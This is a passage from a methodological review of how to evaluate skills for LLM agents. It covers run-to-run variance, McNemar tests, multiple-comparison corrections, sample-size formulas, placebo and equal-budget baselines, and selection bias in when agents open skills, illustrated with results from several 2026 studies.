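The total score usually varies between runs as well. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. An improvement of two or three points between single runs could therefore be due to chance.

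Half of these setups used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Scores still varied, because rounding and the way servers group requests can slightly change the model's calculations. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. The agent in one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the agent in the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

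An agent can solve a large share of a benchmark's tasks in some runs but not others. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times, without skills, on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times, so the outcome varied on 33 tasks (31%).

Repeating every condition is expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each baseline three times and most modified agents once, then judged the single runs against the spread of the baseline runs. This saves money but assumes that the modification doesn't change how much results vary.

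The noise floor also leaves out the luck of which tasks were chosen. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation between repeated answers to the same question from variation due to which questions are in the test. An agent that always gave the same answer to the same task would have a noise floor of zero, but a skill's lift on 100 tasks could still differ from its lift on another 100 tasks of the same kind.

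### The exact McNemar test

The McNemar test asks whether gains outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe several versions. The exact version works as follows:

1. Count the gains and the regressions, and ignore every task with the same result in both conditions.
2. Assume that the skill has no effect, so that each changed task is equally likely to be a gain or a regression, like a coin toss.
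3. Calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. This is the p-value.

In Tank and Nama's results for Claude Code on OfficeQA-Pro, the library written with Anthropic's tool had 10 gains and 2 regressions. Twelve coin tosses can fall in 2¹² = 4,096 ways. One of these has no regressions, 12 have one and 66 have two, which makes 79. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

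p = 158 / 4,096 ≈ 0.039

OpenCode had a larger lift on the same questions, with 15 gains and 6 regressions, but its p-value is 0.078. Its net gain is one task larger and comes from 21 changed tasks instead of 12. A net gain of that size is more likely to arise by chance when more tasks change.

With fewer than six changed tasks, the test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05. Five gains and no regressions give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.063, while six gains and no regressions give 2/64, or 0.031. The programmer whose spreadsheet skill raised the score from 18 to 19 out of 20 therefore could not have gotten a significant result if only one task changed. If the score rose from 10 to 19 with nine gains and no regressions, the p-value would be 0.004.

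The exact test is conservative. Fagerland and colleagues calculated its false-positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, and it averaged 2% at a threshold of 0.05. They recommend the mid-p variant, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario. For OpenCode's 15 gains and 6 regressions, the mid-p value is 0.052, while the 95% interval for the lift just excludes zero, so the result is borderline by either method.

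The test also assumes that tasks vary independently. A server failure during the runs with the skill could cause many regressions at once, which the test would wrongly count as evidence against the skill. This is another reason to run both conditions side by side.

### Testing many skills

With a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive in 18 independent comparisons could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. To reduce that chance, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 18 ≈ 0.0028.

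Five of Tank and Nama's 18 comparisons have p-values below 0.05, and three remain significant after this correction. All three are for Claude Code on SpreadsheetBench, where the libraries raised the pass rate by 11 to 12 percentage points. They are good evidence that skills helped that agent on those tasks, but they are not independent of each other because they share one set of baseline runs.

A corrected p-value depends on which tests the correction covers. *After the Fix* reports one result with a corrected p-value of 0.025 when the correction covers six related tests, and 0.075 when it covers all 24 tests in the paper. Researchers should therefore decide which tests to group together before they see the results.

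Chettupalli and Dingari applied a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the skills that pass. In SkillsBench, 27 of 87 skills passed before the correction and 21 afterwards. In SWE-Skills-Bench, 5 of the 392 combinations they examined of a skill and an agent configuration showed a significant improvement before the correction, and none did afterwards.

Checking results repeatedly creates the same problem for a single skill. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulations, an evaluator repeated a standard test after every new task and accepted the skill as soon as the result was significant. This procedure accepted useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, although each test had a nominal error rate of 5%. Even with a test that remains valid under repeated checking, a useless skill resubmitted until it had been tried 20 times eventually passed in 42.4%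 of simulations.

An evaluator can avoid the problem of repeated checking by fixing the number of tasks in advance. Another option is a test designed for continuous checking, such as the one Chettupalli and Dingari propose, with a stricter threshold for each resubmission.

### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For paired pass/fail results, it depends on the true lift, d, and on the share of tasks whose result changes, s. A standard sample-size formula, also used in medical studies such as *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, is

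n = [ 1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²) ]² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

Suppose a skill raises the pass rate by 5 pp and 20% of tasks change. This means 12.5% gains and 7.5% regressions. With s = 0.20 and d = 0.05, the formula gives

n = [ 1.96 × 0.4472 + 0.84 × 0.4444 ]² / 0.0025 ≈ 625 tasks

The same formula gives the number of tasks for other cases:

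| True lift | Share of tasks that change | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 20% | 155 |
| 5 pp | 20% | 625 |
| 5 pp | 10% | 312 |
| 2 pp | 20% | about 3,900 |

Detecting a lift half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Many of the tests described so far are much too small to detect a lift of 5 percentage points reliably. SkillsBench has 87 tasks in total, and SWE-Skills-Bench has ten per skill, although both use several agent configurations.

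Repeated runs can make up for part of the shortage, because averaging them gives a better estimate of how often the agent solves each task. Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, for models that answer about half correctly. The difference between two models' scores has to reach about 11 pp to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 pp, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4 pp.

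Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points with 80% power takes about nine complete runs of their 500-task benchmark per agent, and that detecting an improvement of 1 point takes about 36. These estimates account only for variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so they do not show whether the improvement would also appear on other tasks.

Detecting harm to a single task is harder still. Zhang and Long estimate that three runs per condition in each of 18 configurations would reliably detect only losses of more than about 24 percentage points on one task, before correcting for multiple tests. Ten runs per condition would lower that threshold to about 13 points.

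### No effect detected and no effect

A p-value above 0.05 can mean that a skill has little effect or that the test was too small to detect one. A confidence interval helps to tell these apart by giving the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true effect about 95% of the time.

Two of Tank and Nama's results for Codex have similar p-values but support different conclusions. On the 392 spreadsheet tasks, the lift with one library was 0.8 pp, with an interval from −3.0 to 4.5. On the 94 document questions, the lift with another library was 2.1 pp, with an interval from −9.7 to 13.9. The spreadsheet result is fairly good evidence against a large effect in either direction, while the document result is compatible with either a very useful skill or a very harmful one. The earlier test of skills on hacking challenges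 also has a wide interval.

How narrow an interval must be depends on the smallest effect that would matter to the person using the skill. The spreadsheet result is enough for a team to reject the skill for that agent and kind of task if the team requires a gain of at least 5 pp, but not if a gain of 2 pp would be worthwhile. If the agent already solved nearly every task, even a narrow interval around zero is little evidence about the skill's effect on harder work.

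An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. The experimenter chooses a margin, such as 5 pp, and tests whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss of that size. *mimeo* (2026), a study of skills built from experts' public work, used such a test with a margin of 0.10 for one of its measures. Zhang and Long did not set a margin. They found no significant loss on any SkillsBench task, but they say this does not prove that the skills are harmless.

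The experimenter should choose the margin, the smallest change that counts, before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that supports the preferred conclusion. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) set its margin at 0.10 in advance, then compared 1,946 pairs of runs with and without skills, scored by the share of a checklist that the agent completed. Among the 879 pairs in which the agent failed the task both times, 20.9% improved by more than 0.10 and 18.7% got worse by more than 0.10. A pass/fail score would have recorded no change in any of these pairs.

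## Placebo text, partial skills and equal budgets

Even when a skill beats an empty baseline by far more than chance would explain, the comparison doesn't show why it helped. If the spreadsheet agent solves 10 of 20 tasks alone and 19 with the skill, the skill may have supplied a fact the agent lacked, such as how a spreadsheet program stores dates. The gain could also come from the added text regardless of its content, a reminder to check the work, or extra steps.

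These explanations lead to different decisions. If the reminder accounts for the gain, one sentence in the system prompt would work as well as the skill. If the extra steps account for it, the programmer could raise the step limit and delete the skill. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to give the baseline agent something in place of the full skill, such as irrelevant text, part of the skill, or the same budget to spend another way.

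### Irrelevant skills of the same length

*SkillCenter* presents a library of 216,938 skills and tests it against a placebo. Four models attempted a pool of about 2,000 programming and data-processing tasks, such as database queries and file conversions. They worked with no skills, with three skills picked from the library by keyword search, and with a placebo of three fixed skills of matched length that were unrelated to the task. The models answered in one go, without a harness or tools, so the results apply to skill text in a prompt rather than to full agents.

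| Model | Tasks | No skills | Retrieved skills | Placebo skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 454 | 96% | 96% (+1) | 96% (+1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,979 | 87% | 83% (−77) | 84% (−57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 499 | 93% | 91% (−9) | 91% (−7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 500 | 93% | 92% (−4) | 93% (0) |

The figures in brackets are gains minus regressions, compared with no skills.

The retrieved skills never beat the placebo. With Haiku, they lost a net 77 tasks against the empty baseline (p < 0.001). The irrelevant skills lost a net 57, so most of the damage probably came from the added text. With only an empty baseline, the whole loss could have been mistaken for the effect of bad advice. The 20-task difference between the two skill conditions is 1% of the pool, and the researchers treat them as statistically indistinguishable.

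The models already solved 87% to 96% of these tasks, which left little room for the retrieved skills to help. The researchers therefore wrote 260 small tasks with arbitrary rules, such as an invented checksum, that only an accompanying skill explained. Every model scored 0% whether it had no skill, the placebo or retrieved skills. With the accompanying skill, Haiku scored 72% and the other three scored 98% to 100%.

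Another 18 tasks required specific values from real skills in the library, such as the reagent doses in a published experiment. The models scored 61% to 78% with the right skill and again scored 0% in the other three conditions.

Irrelevant text of the same length produced no gains on these tasks, so the content of the right skill must account for the improvement. The results don't show how much skills help in practice, because the researchers designed the tasks to be unsolvable without the skill. Solving one of the 18 tasks is close to copying a number out of a document. Together with the results on ordinary tasks, they support the modest conclusion that the right skill helps a model that lacks the information, while loosely related skills do not help a model that already has it.

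### What makes a placebo fair

Haiku's loss of 57 tasks, or 2.9 percentage points, shows that irrelevant text can do harm. The loss would be significant on a McNemar test even if as many tasks had switched between pass and fail as the pass rates allow. An experiment with a placebo therefore still needs the empty baseline. If a placebo lowers the pass rate by 3 percentage points and a real skill leaves it unchanged, the skill beats the placebo, but the user gains nothing by installing it.

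A placebo can also help. Chettupalli and Dingari ran their admission test on a published skill for writing news briefs in Associated Press style. Their placebo matched the skill's length and gave general advice on news writing, verification and corrections, but none of the rules they graded. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 9 of 44 tasks with the placebo and 1 without it. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from NVIDIA, passed 8 of 68 with the placebo and none without it.

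With the placebo, Haiku replaced "more than" with "over", as the real skill requires, in 12 of the 31 briefs that needed the change, compared with none without it. Chettupalli and Dingari suggest that the advice led the models to treat the task as newsroom work and apply conventions they had already learned. Their test shows that the text raised the pass rate but does not establish the reason.

The real skill still added much more than the placebo. In a small trial with 20 tasks per condition, Haiku passed 16 with the skill, 2 with the placebo and none without either.

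Chettupalli and Dingari conclude that a placebo that cannot help must come from an unrelated activity. The office-supplies guide that other researchers gave to data-analysis agents is one such placebo. A placebo about the same activity can test whether a skill's specific rules add anything to general advice. The randomly chosen coding rules that helped as much as expert ones were closer to this same-activity kind.

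Some placebos have almost no effect. On a task of adding up revenue from a list of orders, Haiku passed 98 of 209 with a placebo and 97 without. This is better evidence that the placebo is inert than two equal scores near 0% or 100% would be, because the pass rate could easily have risen or fallen.

On mathematics questions, placebo text about general work habits lowered the pass rate by 5.6 percentage points with Haiku and 11.3 with Nemotron. Chettupalli and Dingari's procedure stops a test early when the results look poor, which tends to exaggerate losses. The placebo is still useful for judging the three published mathematics skills they tested on the same questions. One skill lowered Haiku's pass rate by 5.0 percentage points, about as much as the placebo did, so there is little reason to attribute the drop to its mathematical advice.

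The agent also has to read the placebo. In an ordinary harness, an agent has no reason to open a placebo skill about office supplies, so the placebo adds one line of description while the real skill adds thousands of tokens. *SkillCenter* avoided this by putting the text directly in the prompt, as did Chettupalli and Dingari. Experimenters who want to keep normal loading could instead use the descriptions-only condition mentioned earlier.

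### Changing one part of a skill

A placebo replaces the whole skill, so it cannot show which parts of the skill matter. In a component ablation, the experimenter removes or changes one part and keeps the rest.

In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) rewrote the skills for 30 SkillsBench tasks in four ways: as general principles, as procedures, as the same procedures with a worked example, and as a step-by-step checklist. Two models attempted every task five times in each condition, for 1,800 runs in total.

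| Condition | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| Principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedures | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedures with an example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the skill scored higher than no skill, by 18.0 to 36.0 pp. The differences between versions were much smaller. The checklist scored 0.7 pp above the principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 pp below them with DeepSeek, and both differences could be due to chance. Adding an example raised scores by 0.7 pp and 1.3 pp. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 16 pp, so an example might still improve scores by a few points.

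Xu and Wu did not include a placebo or fully control the versions' length. Still, five differently worded texts all produced large gains, which suggests the information they share matters more than how they present it. *SkillJuror* (2026) uses a similar design to study how a skill is organised, comparing a flat version with one that reveals its contents in stages while keeping the task knowledge the same.

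People also shorten skills to save money. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, tested this on 40 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts per task in each of ten conditions. These are the main results for the smaller of their two models, GPT-5.4 mini:

| Version of the skill | Skill length (tokens) | Pass rate | Tokens used per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
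| No skill | 0 | 26.7% | 47,435 | $0.0078 |
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% | 47,529 | $0.0062 |
| Program removes sentences | 3,566 | 44.2% | 46,089 | $0.0066 |
| Model rewrites as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% | 50,726 | $0.0066 |
| Model rewrites under headings | 2,981 | 29.2% | 48,981 | $0.0075 |
| Agent gets selected parts | 2,080 | 34.2% | 46,072 | $0.0071 |

Shortening the skill saved no money. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, and the skill is a small part of it. The provider also charges a lower rate for text it has already processed. That rate applied to 95% of the input tokens, so cutting the skill removes tokens that are already cheap.

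The versions rewritten by a model passed less often than the original. Xu and Wu attribute this to the rewriting, since a model may drop details that turn out to matter during the task. But the two rewrites in the table also cut the skill by 34% and 39%, compared with 22% for the program, so the lost material could explain the difference without any harm from rewording. It would be fairer to compare the rewrites with versions that a program had cut to the same length. None of the differences between versions was significant after correction for multiple tests.

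The same table helps rule out extra computation as the source of the skills' benefit. GPT-5.4 mini used almost exactly as many tokens with the original skill as without one, but its pass rate was 15.8 percentage points higher with the skill.

### Skills compared with records of earlier runs

Readers can easily mistake a comparison between two ways of presenting the same experience for a comparison with no experience. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected successful and failed agent runs on tasks from SkillsBench and two versions of Terminal-Bench. It turned the same runs into either a workflow memory (a cleaned-up record of what the agent did) or a skill that condensed the record into general steps. Agents then attempted the tasks with the memory, with the skill, or with neither.

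Across 528 matched sets of three runs, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the workflow memory and 59.1% with neither. The paper's main result is the skill's 6.06-percentage-point advantage over the memory (95% interval 0.76 to 11.36). About half of that gap arises because agents did worse with the memory than with neither. The skill's advantage over neither was only 2.84 points (95% interval −2.27 to 7.95), so the true effect may be zero. This smaller figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to install such skills at all, while the larger one is useful to a developer who has already decided to store past experience and is choosing a format. Each skill also came from earlier runs on the same task, so the benefit on new tasks may be lower.

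Jiang and colleagues also tried to explain why skills work. A language model read the matched logs and classified what the skill had done in each case. It labelled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, set of tools or list of checks, and only 4.5% "knowledge injection", meaning the skill supplied facts the agent lacked.

These labels are weak evidence about causes. The model classified 61.6% of the runs with a skill as successes guided by the skill. That is nearly all of the successes in those runs, but agents without a skill succeeded almost as often. The model also gave that label to 10.4% of the runs to which the researchers had added no skill. A person checked how the researchers had built the categories, but not the full set of classifications.

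The low share for knowledge is also less surprising given that a skill condensed from an agent's own runs can contain only what the agent already knew or discovered in those runs. *SkillCenter* found the opposite pattern because its researchers wrote tasks around facts the models could not have known.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Google's Gemini CLI harness, attempted 26 Terminal-Bench tasks five times each with different kinds of added text:

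| Added text | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Short plan based on the task | 47.7% |
| Template for testing the work | 59.2% |
| Workflow memory | 62.3% |
| Skill | 79.2% |

The template told the agent to set out the conditions for success, check its intermediate results and verify the final one. This is close to a reminder to be careful, and it gained 9.2 pp, about a third of the skill's 29.2 pp, so most of the skill's gain must come from something else.

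The 79.2% comes from skills based only on successful runs, the best of the six mixtures of successes and failures tested. Skills based only on failed runs scored 47.7% on the same tasks, slightly below the score with no skill. Both kinds of skill had the same format and came from the same skill-writing procedure, so having the format of a skill was not enough to raise the score.

The researchers did not equalise computation. On the 83 tasks with complete records, agents with skills used 22% more tokens than agents with workflow memories, and their success rate was 4.8 percentage points higher. Some of that advantage could come from the extra computation.

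### The same budget without a skill

A bad skill can look good if it helps a model stay within its token limit. Chettupalli and Dingari wrote a skill with false shortcuts for their mathematics questions. It lowered Haiku's pass rate by 31 pp. Nemotron's pass rate over 600 questions was 5.7 pp higher with the skill, although this gain was not statistically certain. Nemotron reached its limit of 16,000 tokens in 35% of its answers without the skill and in 1% with it. The skill probably helped by letting Nemotron finish within the limit, and a higher limit might have achieved the same without false advice.

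*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods for web agents to learn as they work through a series of tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes plain-language workflows, Agent Skill Induction (ASI) writes reusable Python functions, and ReasoningBank stores short lessons from successes and failures. All three make extra model calls to write or retrieve this material, and they lengthen the agent's prompt at every step.

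The researchers counted all of those tokens and asked whether a plain agent could make better use of them. They allowed the plain agent 15 steps per task, compared with 10 for agents with one of the methods, and used a simple program to remove duplicated text from the web pages that agent read. Each setup attempted 655 tasks three times on four simulated websites from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. The table gives average success and total tokens per task.

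| Setup | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.8%, 73,600 | 32.7%, 90,200 | 42.1%, 95,500 |
| AWM | 39.3%, 99,300 | 27.0%, 88,500 | 38.0%, 115,000 |
| ASI | 41.0%, 107,300 | 29.0%, 99,800 | 40.2%, 125,800 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3%, 82,600 | 24.6%, 81,000 | 37.0%, 101,900 |

The plain agent had the highest average success with every model and used the fewest tokens with two of the three. With the third, GPT-5.4 mini, it used more tokens than two of the alternatives. On a separate set of business-software tasks, it tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6% and used fewer tokens.

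Hajimiri and colleagues matched the budgets only approximately. They limited steps rather than tokens, and tokens per step vary with the page and the agent's choices. The three methods also used different totals, so there was no single figure to match. On a few tasks, the plain agent used a larger budget than at least one of the methods it was compared with. Zhang argues that a strict comparison needs a maximum budget fixed in advance and a rule for how each setup divides it, because the amount an agent uses is itself a result of the experiment.

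The plain agent also received two changes at once, more steps and trimmed pages. The researchers separated them with Gemini 3 Flash. These averages over all four websites are calculated from their results for each site:

| Plain agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, full pages | 41.4% | 73,000 |
| 10 steps, trimmed pages | 42.6% | 64,000 |
| 15 steps, full pages | 45.4% | 83,000 |
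| 15 steps, trimmed pages | 44.8% | 74,000 |

The extra steps produced most of the gain, and trimming mainly saved tokens. The first row may be the most important because it shows that the plain agent, given the same 10 steps and untrimmed pages as the three methods, matched the best of them, ASI, with about a third fewer tokens. With this model, an ordinary no-skill baseline would have been enough to show that the methods added nothing on average.

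The researchers tested whether the three methods would do better with trimmed pages or more steps. On the shopping site, trimming saved tokens but did not lift any of the methods above the plain agent. They then ran Qwen on three of the sites with higher budgets, allowing 20 steps for the plain agent and 15 for the others. The plain agent succeeded on 48.6% of tasks and used 106,200 tokens per task, while ASI succeeded on 47.4% and used 145,600. The 1.2 pp lead could easily be chance, but the 27% saving in tokens is substantial.

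These results are evidence against three ways of learning during a test, and weaker evidence against skills in general. On the shopping site, about half the times AWM wrote a workflow, it did so after a failed run that the language model judging the runs had mistaken for a success. A person who writes a skill in advance can avoid that error. They can also spread the work of writing it over many later tasks, which is why Hajimiri and colleagues exclude skills prepared in advance from their conclusion. They also note that most of their tasks were self-contained, so there was little to gain from remembering earlier ones.

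Instead of giving the plain agent more steps, evaluators can use an equal budget to run it again, which helps when someone can recognise a correct result. The two identical runs on XBOW's web-hacking challenges together solved 81 tasks, 11 more than either run alone.

### Which baseline each claim needs

A claim that a skill's content helps requires a comparison with a placebo of the same length, about an unrelated activity, that the agent reads in the same way as the real skill. It also requires an empty baseline, in case the placebo does harm. For a claim about specific rules, such as those of a house style, a better placebo is general advice about the same work.

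A recommendation to switch a skill on is a claim about the whole package, so testing it requires only the no-skill baseline, with the agent set up as people will use it. A newsroom that gets better briefs has little reason to care whether the rules or the general framing improved them. Extra computation is also part of the package, so the experimenter only has to report how much is used.

The claim that a skill is "the best use of the money" needs an equal-budget baseline, in which the plain agent spends the same amount on the most promising alternative, such as more steps, a second attempt or a better model. In Xu and Wu's study of shortened skills, adding the original skill raised GPT-5.4 mini's pass rate by 15.8 pp at no extra cost. Switching to GPT-5.5 with the same skill added another 21.7 pp at about 6.5 times the cost. For someone using the smaller model, the skill is the cheaper improvement.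 Someone who pays for the larger model would probably still benefit from a skill on tasks like these, since the original skill raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 36.0 pp in Xu and Wu's study of differently worded skills.

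## Whether agents find and follow the skills they are given

An agent may have a skill installed and never open it. Logs record whether the agent opened the skill in each run. Comparing the runs in which it did with the runs in which it didn't is a misleading way to measure the skill's effect, because the agent chose when to open it.

Suppose an agent opens its spreadsheet skill on 12 of 20 tasks and solves 11 of them, then solves 4 of the other 8 without opening it. The pass rates are 92% and 50%, but the difference of 42 percentage points may come from the tasks rather than the skill. The agent may open the skill on tasks about dates because the skill's description mentions them, and those tasks may be easier. If the agent solves the same 11 tasks with no skill installed, the skill added nothing, and the whole difference is between the two groups of tasks. If an agent instead opens skills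 only when a task looks hard, the same comparison would make a useful skill appear harmful.

### Skill Following

In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) made this comparison and a fairer one with the same 17 models. Each model attempted short programming problems with a tool for searching a library of nine coding skills. A search put the full text of the three best matches into the model's context. Each model also attempted the same problems without the tool.

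The first comparison uses only the runs with the tool. It is the pass rate on tasks where the model retrieved a skill minus the pass rate on tasks where it did not. The second is a paired comparison of the model's results with and without the tool, using only the tasks where it retrieved a skill.

Thirteen models retrieved skills often enough for both comparisons on three 80-task samples from MBPP+, a set of Python problems. The comparisons disagreed on whether skills helped or hurt for 5, 6 and 3 of these models in the three samples, respectively. In 10 of these 14 disagreements, skills looked helpful in the first comparison and harmful in the second. The other four went the opposite way, as did all three disagreements on HumanEval+, another set of problems.

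| Model and tasks | Retrieved a skill, minus did not | With the tool, minus without, on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MBPP+ sample 1 | +6.2 pp | −15.6 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MBPP+ sample 2 | +16.2 pp | −15.9 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MBPP+ sample 3 | +4.4 pp | −22.2 pp |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+ sample 3 | +46.2 pp | −23.1 pp |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 pp | +15.5 pp |

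Gemini is the clearest case. Over the three samples, it retrieved a skill on 196 tasks, with 5 gains and 40 regressions, a split far too uneven to be chance.

DeepSeek's +46.2 pp shows how unreliable the first comparison can be. The model retrieved a skill on 78 of the 80 tasks, leaving only two in the other group. The published figures imply that it solved 36 of the 78 and neither of the other two. Without the tool, it solved 54 of the same 78.

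Some of the other disagreements are between small numbers, such as +1.8 and −1.4 pp for GLM4-32B, and could easily be due to chance. Many of the models are also small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how often skills harm current agents. But the flaw in the first comparison does not depend on the model. Cho and Park used the runs without the tool to measure how hard the two groups of tasks were, and found substantial differences.

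It is less clear whether bad advice in the skills caused the regressions. GPT-5.5 labelled 85 regressions from Gemini and DeepSeek and, in 58 of them, found no clear sign that the answer had used the retrieved skill. Irrelevant skills did about as much damage as the original ones, with changes of −15.4 pp versus −17.9 pp for Gemini and −15.1 pp versus −15.9 pp for DeepSeek.

On a test of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.8 percentage points lower with the search tool than without it, even though it retrieved no skills. The skills' text therefore cannot explain the loss.

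### Luck within a task

Pairing removes differences between tasks, but two runs of the same task also differ by chance, and chance can affect whether the agent opens a skill. Zhang illustrates this with an imaginary agent whose success on every task depends on a fair coin toss. The skill has no effect, but the agent opens it exactly when the coin lands on success.

If an experimenter keeps only the tasks where the agent opened the skill, the agent will have passed all of them, even though the skill has no effect. If separate coin flips decide the runs without the skill, those runs pass half of these tasks, and the paired difference is +50 percentage points. If the same flips decide both sets of runs, the runs without the skill also pass all of these tasks, and the difference is zero.

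An event early in a run can affect both whether the agent opens a skill and whether it succeeds. An agent that quickly understands a task may be more likely to recognise that a skill applies, but it would also have been more likely to succeed without the skill. An agent that has made an early mistake may open a skill to get help and then fail anyway.

Zhang separates these effects in a formula. Let R = 1 mean that the agent opened a skill in the run where it could. Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the results of the runs with and without the library, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) as expected success on task x, as before, the paired difference on the selected tasks is

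E[ μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) | R = 1 ] + E[ Y₁ − μ₁(x) | R = 1 ] − E[ Y₀ − μ₀(x) | R = 1 ]

The first term is the average effect of having the library, weighted toward tasks where the agent opens a skill more often. The second is the luck of the selected runs with the library, and the third is the luck of the runs paired with them. In the coin example, the sum is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 with separate coins and 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with a shared coin.

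Cho and Park gave both runs of a pair the same random seed, a number that sets the model's random choices. This may not give both runs the same randomness, because the two prompts differ and the same seed can lead to different text. The size and direction of any remaining bias are therefore unknown. Cho and Park acknowledge this and don't present their paired measure as an unbiased causal effect.

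This bias can distort the result less when an agent opens skills on nearly every task, because the experimenter then discards almost no tasks. DeepSeek's loss of 23.1 percentage points covers 78 of 80 tasks, so it is close to a comparison on the whole sample. It is good evidence that the search tool and library together hurt DeepSeek's performance, but it doesn't separate the effect of reading a skill from the effect of having the tool.

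### An experiment on opening a skill

To isolate the effect of opening a skill, the experimenter has to control that decision. Zhang's proposal amounts to the following procedure:

1. Let the agent work until it is about to open a skill, then save the complete state of the run, including its files and conversation.
2. Continue from copies of that state. Open the skill in some copies and keep it closed in the others.
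3. Keep the visible skill descriptions, the remaining budget and the rules for the rest of the run the same.
4. Let every copy finish, and compare the pass rates.

All the copies share the same history, so earlier luck cannot favour either group. The result applies to the moments when this agent would open a skill, which are the relevant ones for judging whether opening it helped.

The copies have to run to the end, because an old log can't show what the agent would have done after a different choice. Zhang cites an experiment by Gonuguntla in which switching models partway through software tasks changed 61% to 94% of the later actions. In one configuration, even copies that kept the same model diverged more than 90% of the time, so each saved state needs several continuations.

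The closest study in Zhang's review presents SkillApt, a method for deciding whether a skill is worth loading. The study compared matched runs with and without a candidate skill, but the method bases its decision on the question rather than on the state of a run in progress. SkillApt loaded a skill for 31.5% of the test questions and reached 83.8% accuracy, the same as always loading the top search result. Most of the loads it avoided therefore had no net benefit.

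### Searching a large collection

A simpler experiment is to vary which skills are available and whether the agent must open them, then compare pass rates on all tasks, so that the agent's choices don't affect which tasks are counted. This doesn't isolate the effect of opening a skill at a particular moment.

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, from April 2026, used this design on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. The hand-picked skills come with the benchmark. The large collection contains 34,198 skills from public repositories, and the agent retrieved five of them per task.

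| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked, and the agent must open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked, and the agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Large collection, including the hand-picked skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Large collection, without the hand-picked skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

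Claude's lift from skills is 20.0 percentage points when it must open the right skills, 4.7 when it has to find them, and 3.0 when the collection no longer contains them. Part of the loss comes from search, since the best search method, tested with Claude, put only 65.5% of the hand-picked skills among its top five results.

Claude also left good skills unopened when they were already installed. It opened all the hand-picked skills in 49% of runs when no others were installed. When the researchers added irrelevant skills, that figure fell to 31%, and Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. Kimi opened at least one hand-picked skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude. Forcing Kimi to open them all did not improve its score, so getting it to open more skills would probably achieve little.

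In the hardest condition, Kimi and Qwen scored 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points below their no-skill baselines. The paper suggests that this is because irrelevant skills mislead weaker models, but drops this small could easily be due to chance.

Claude recovered much of its loss when it tried the task first and then combined the retrieved skills into a new one. Its pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. The same procedure did not help when the collection lacked the hand-picked skills (38.4% before, 37.9% after). The first attempt also serves as practice, and no agent practised without skills, so some of the gain may come from the practice.

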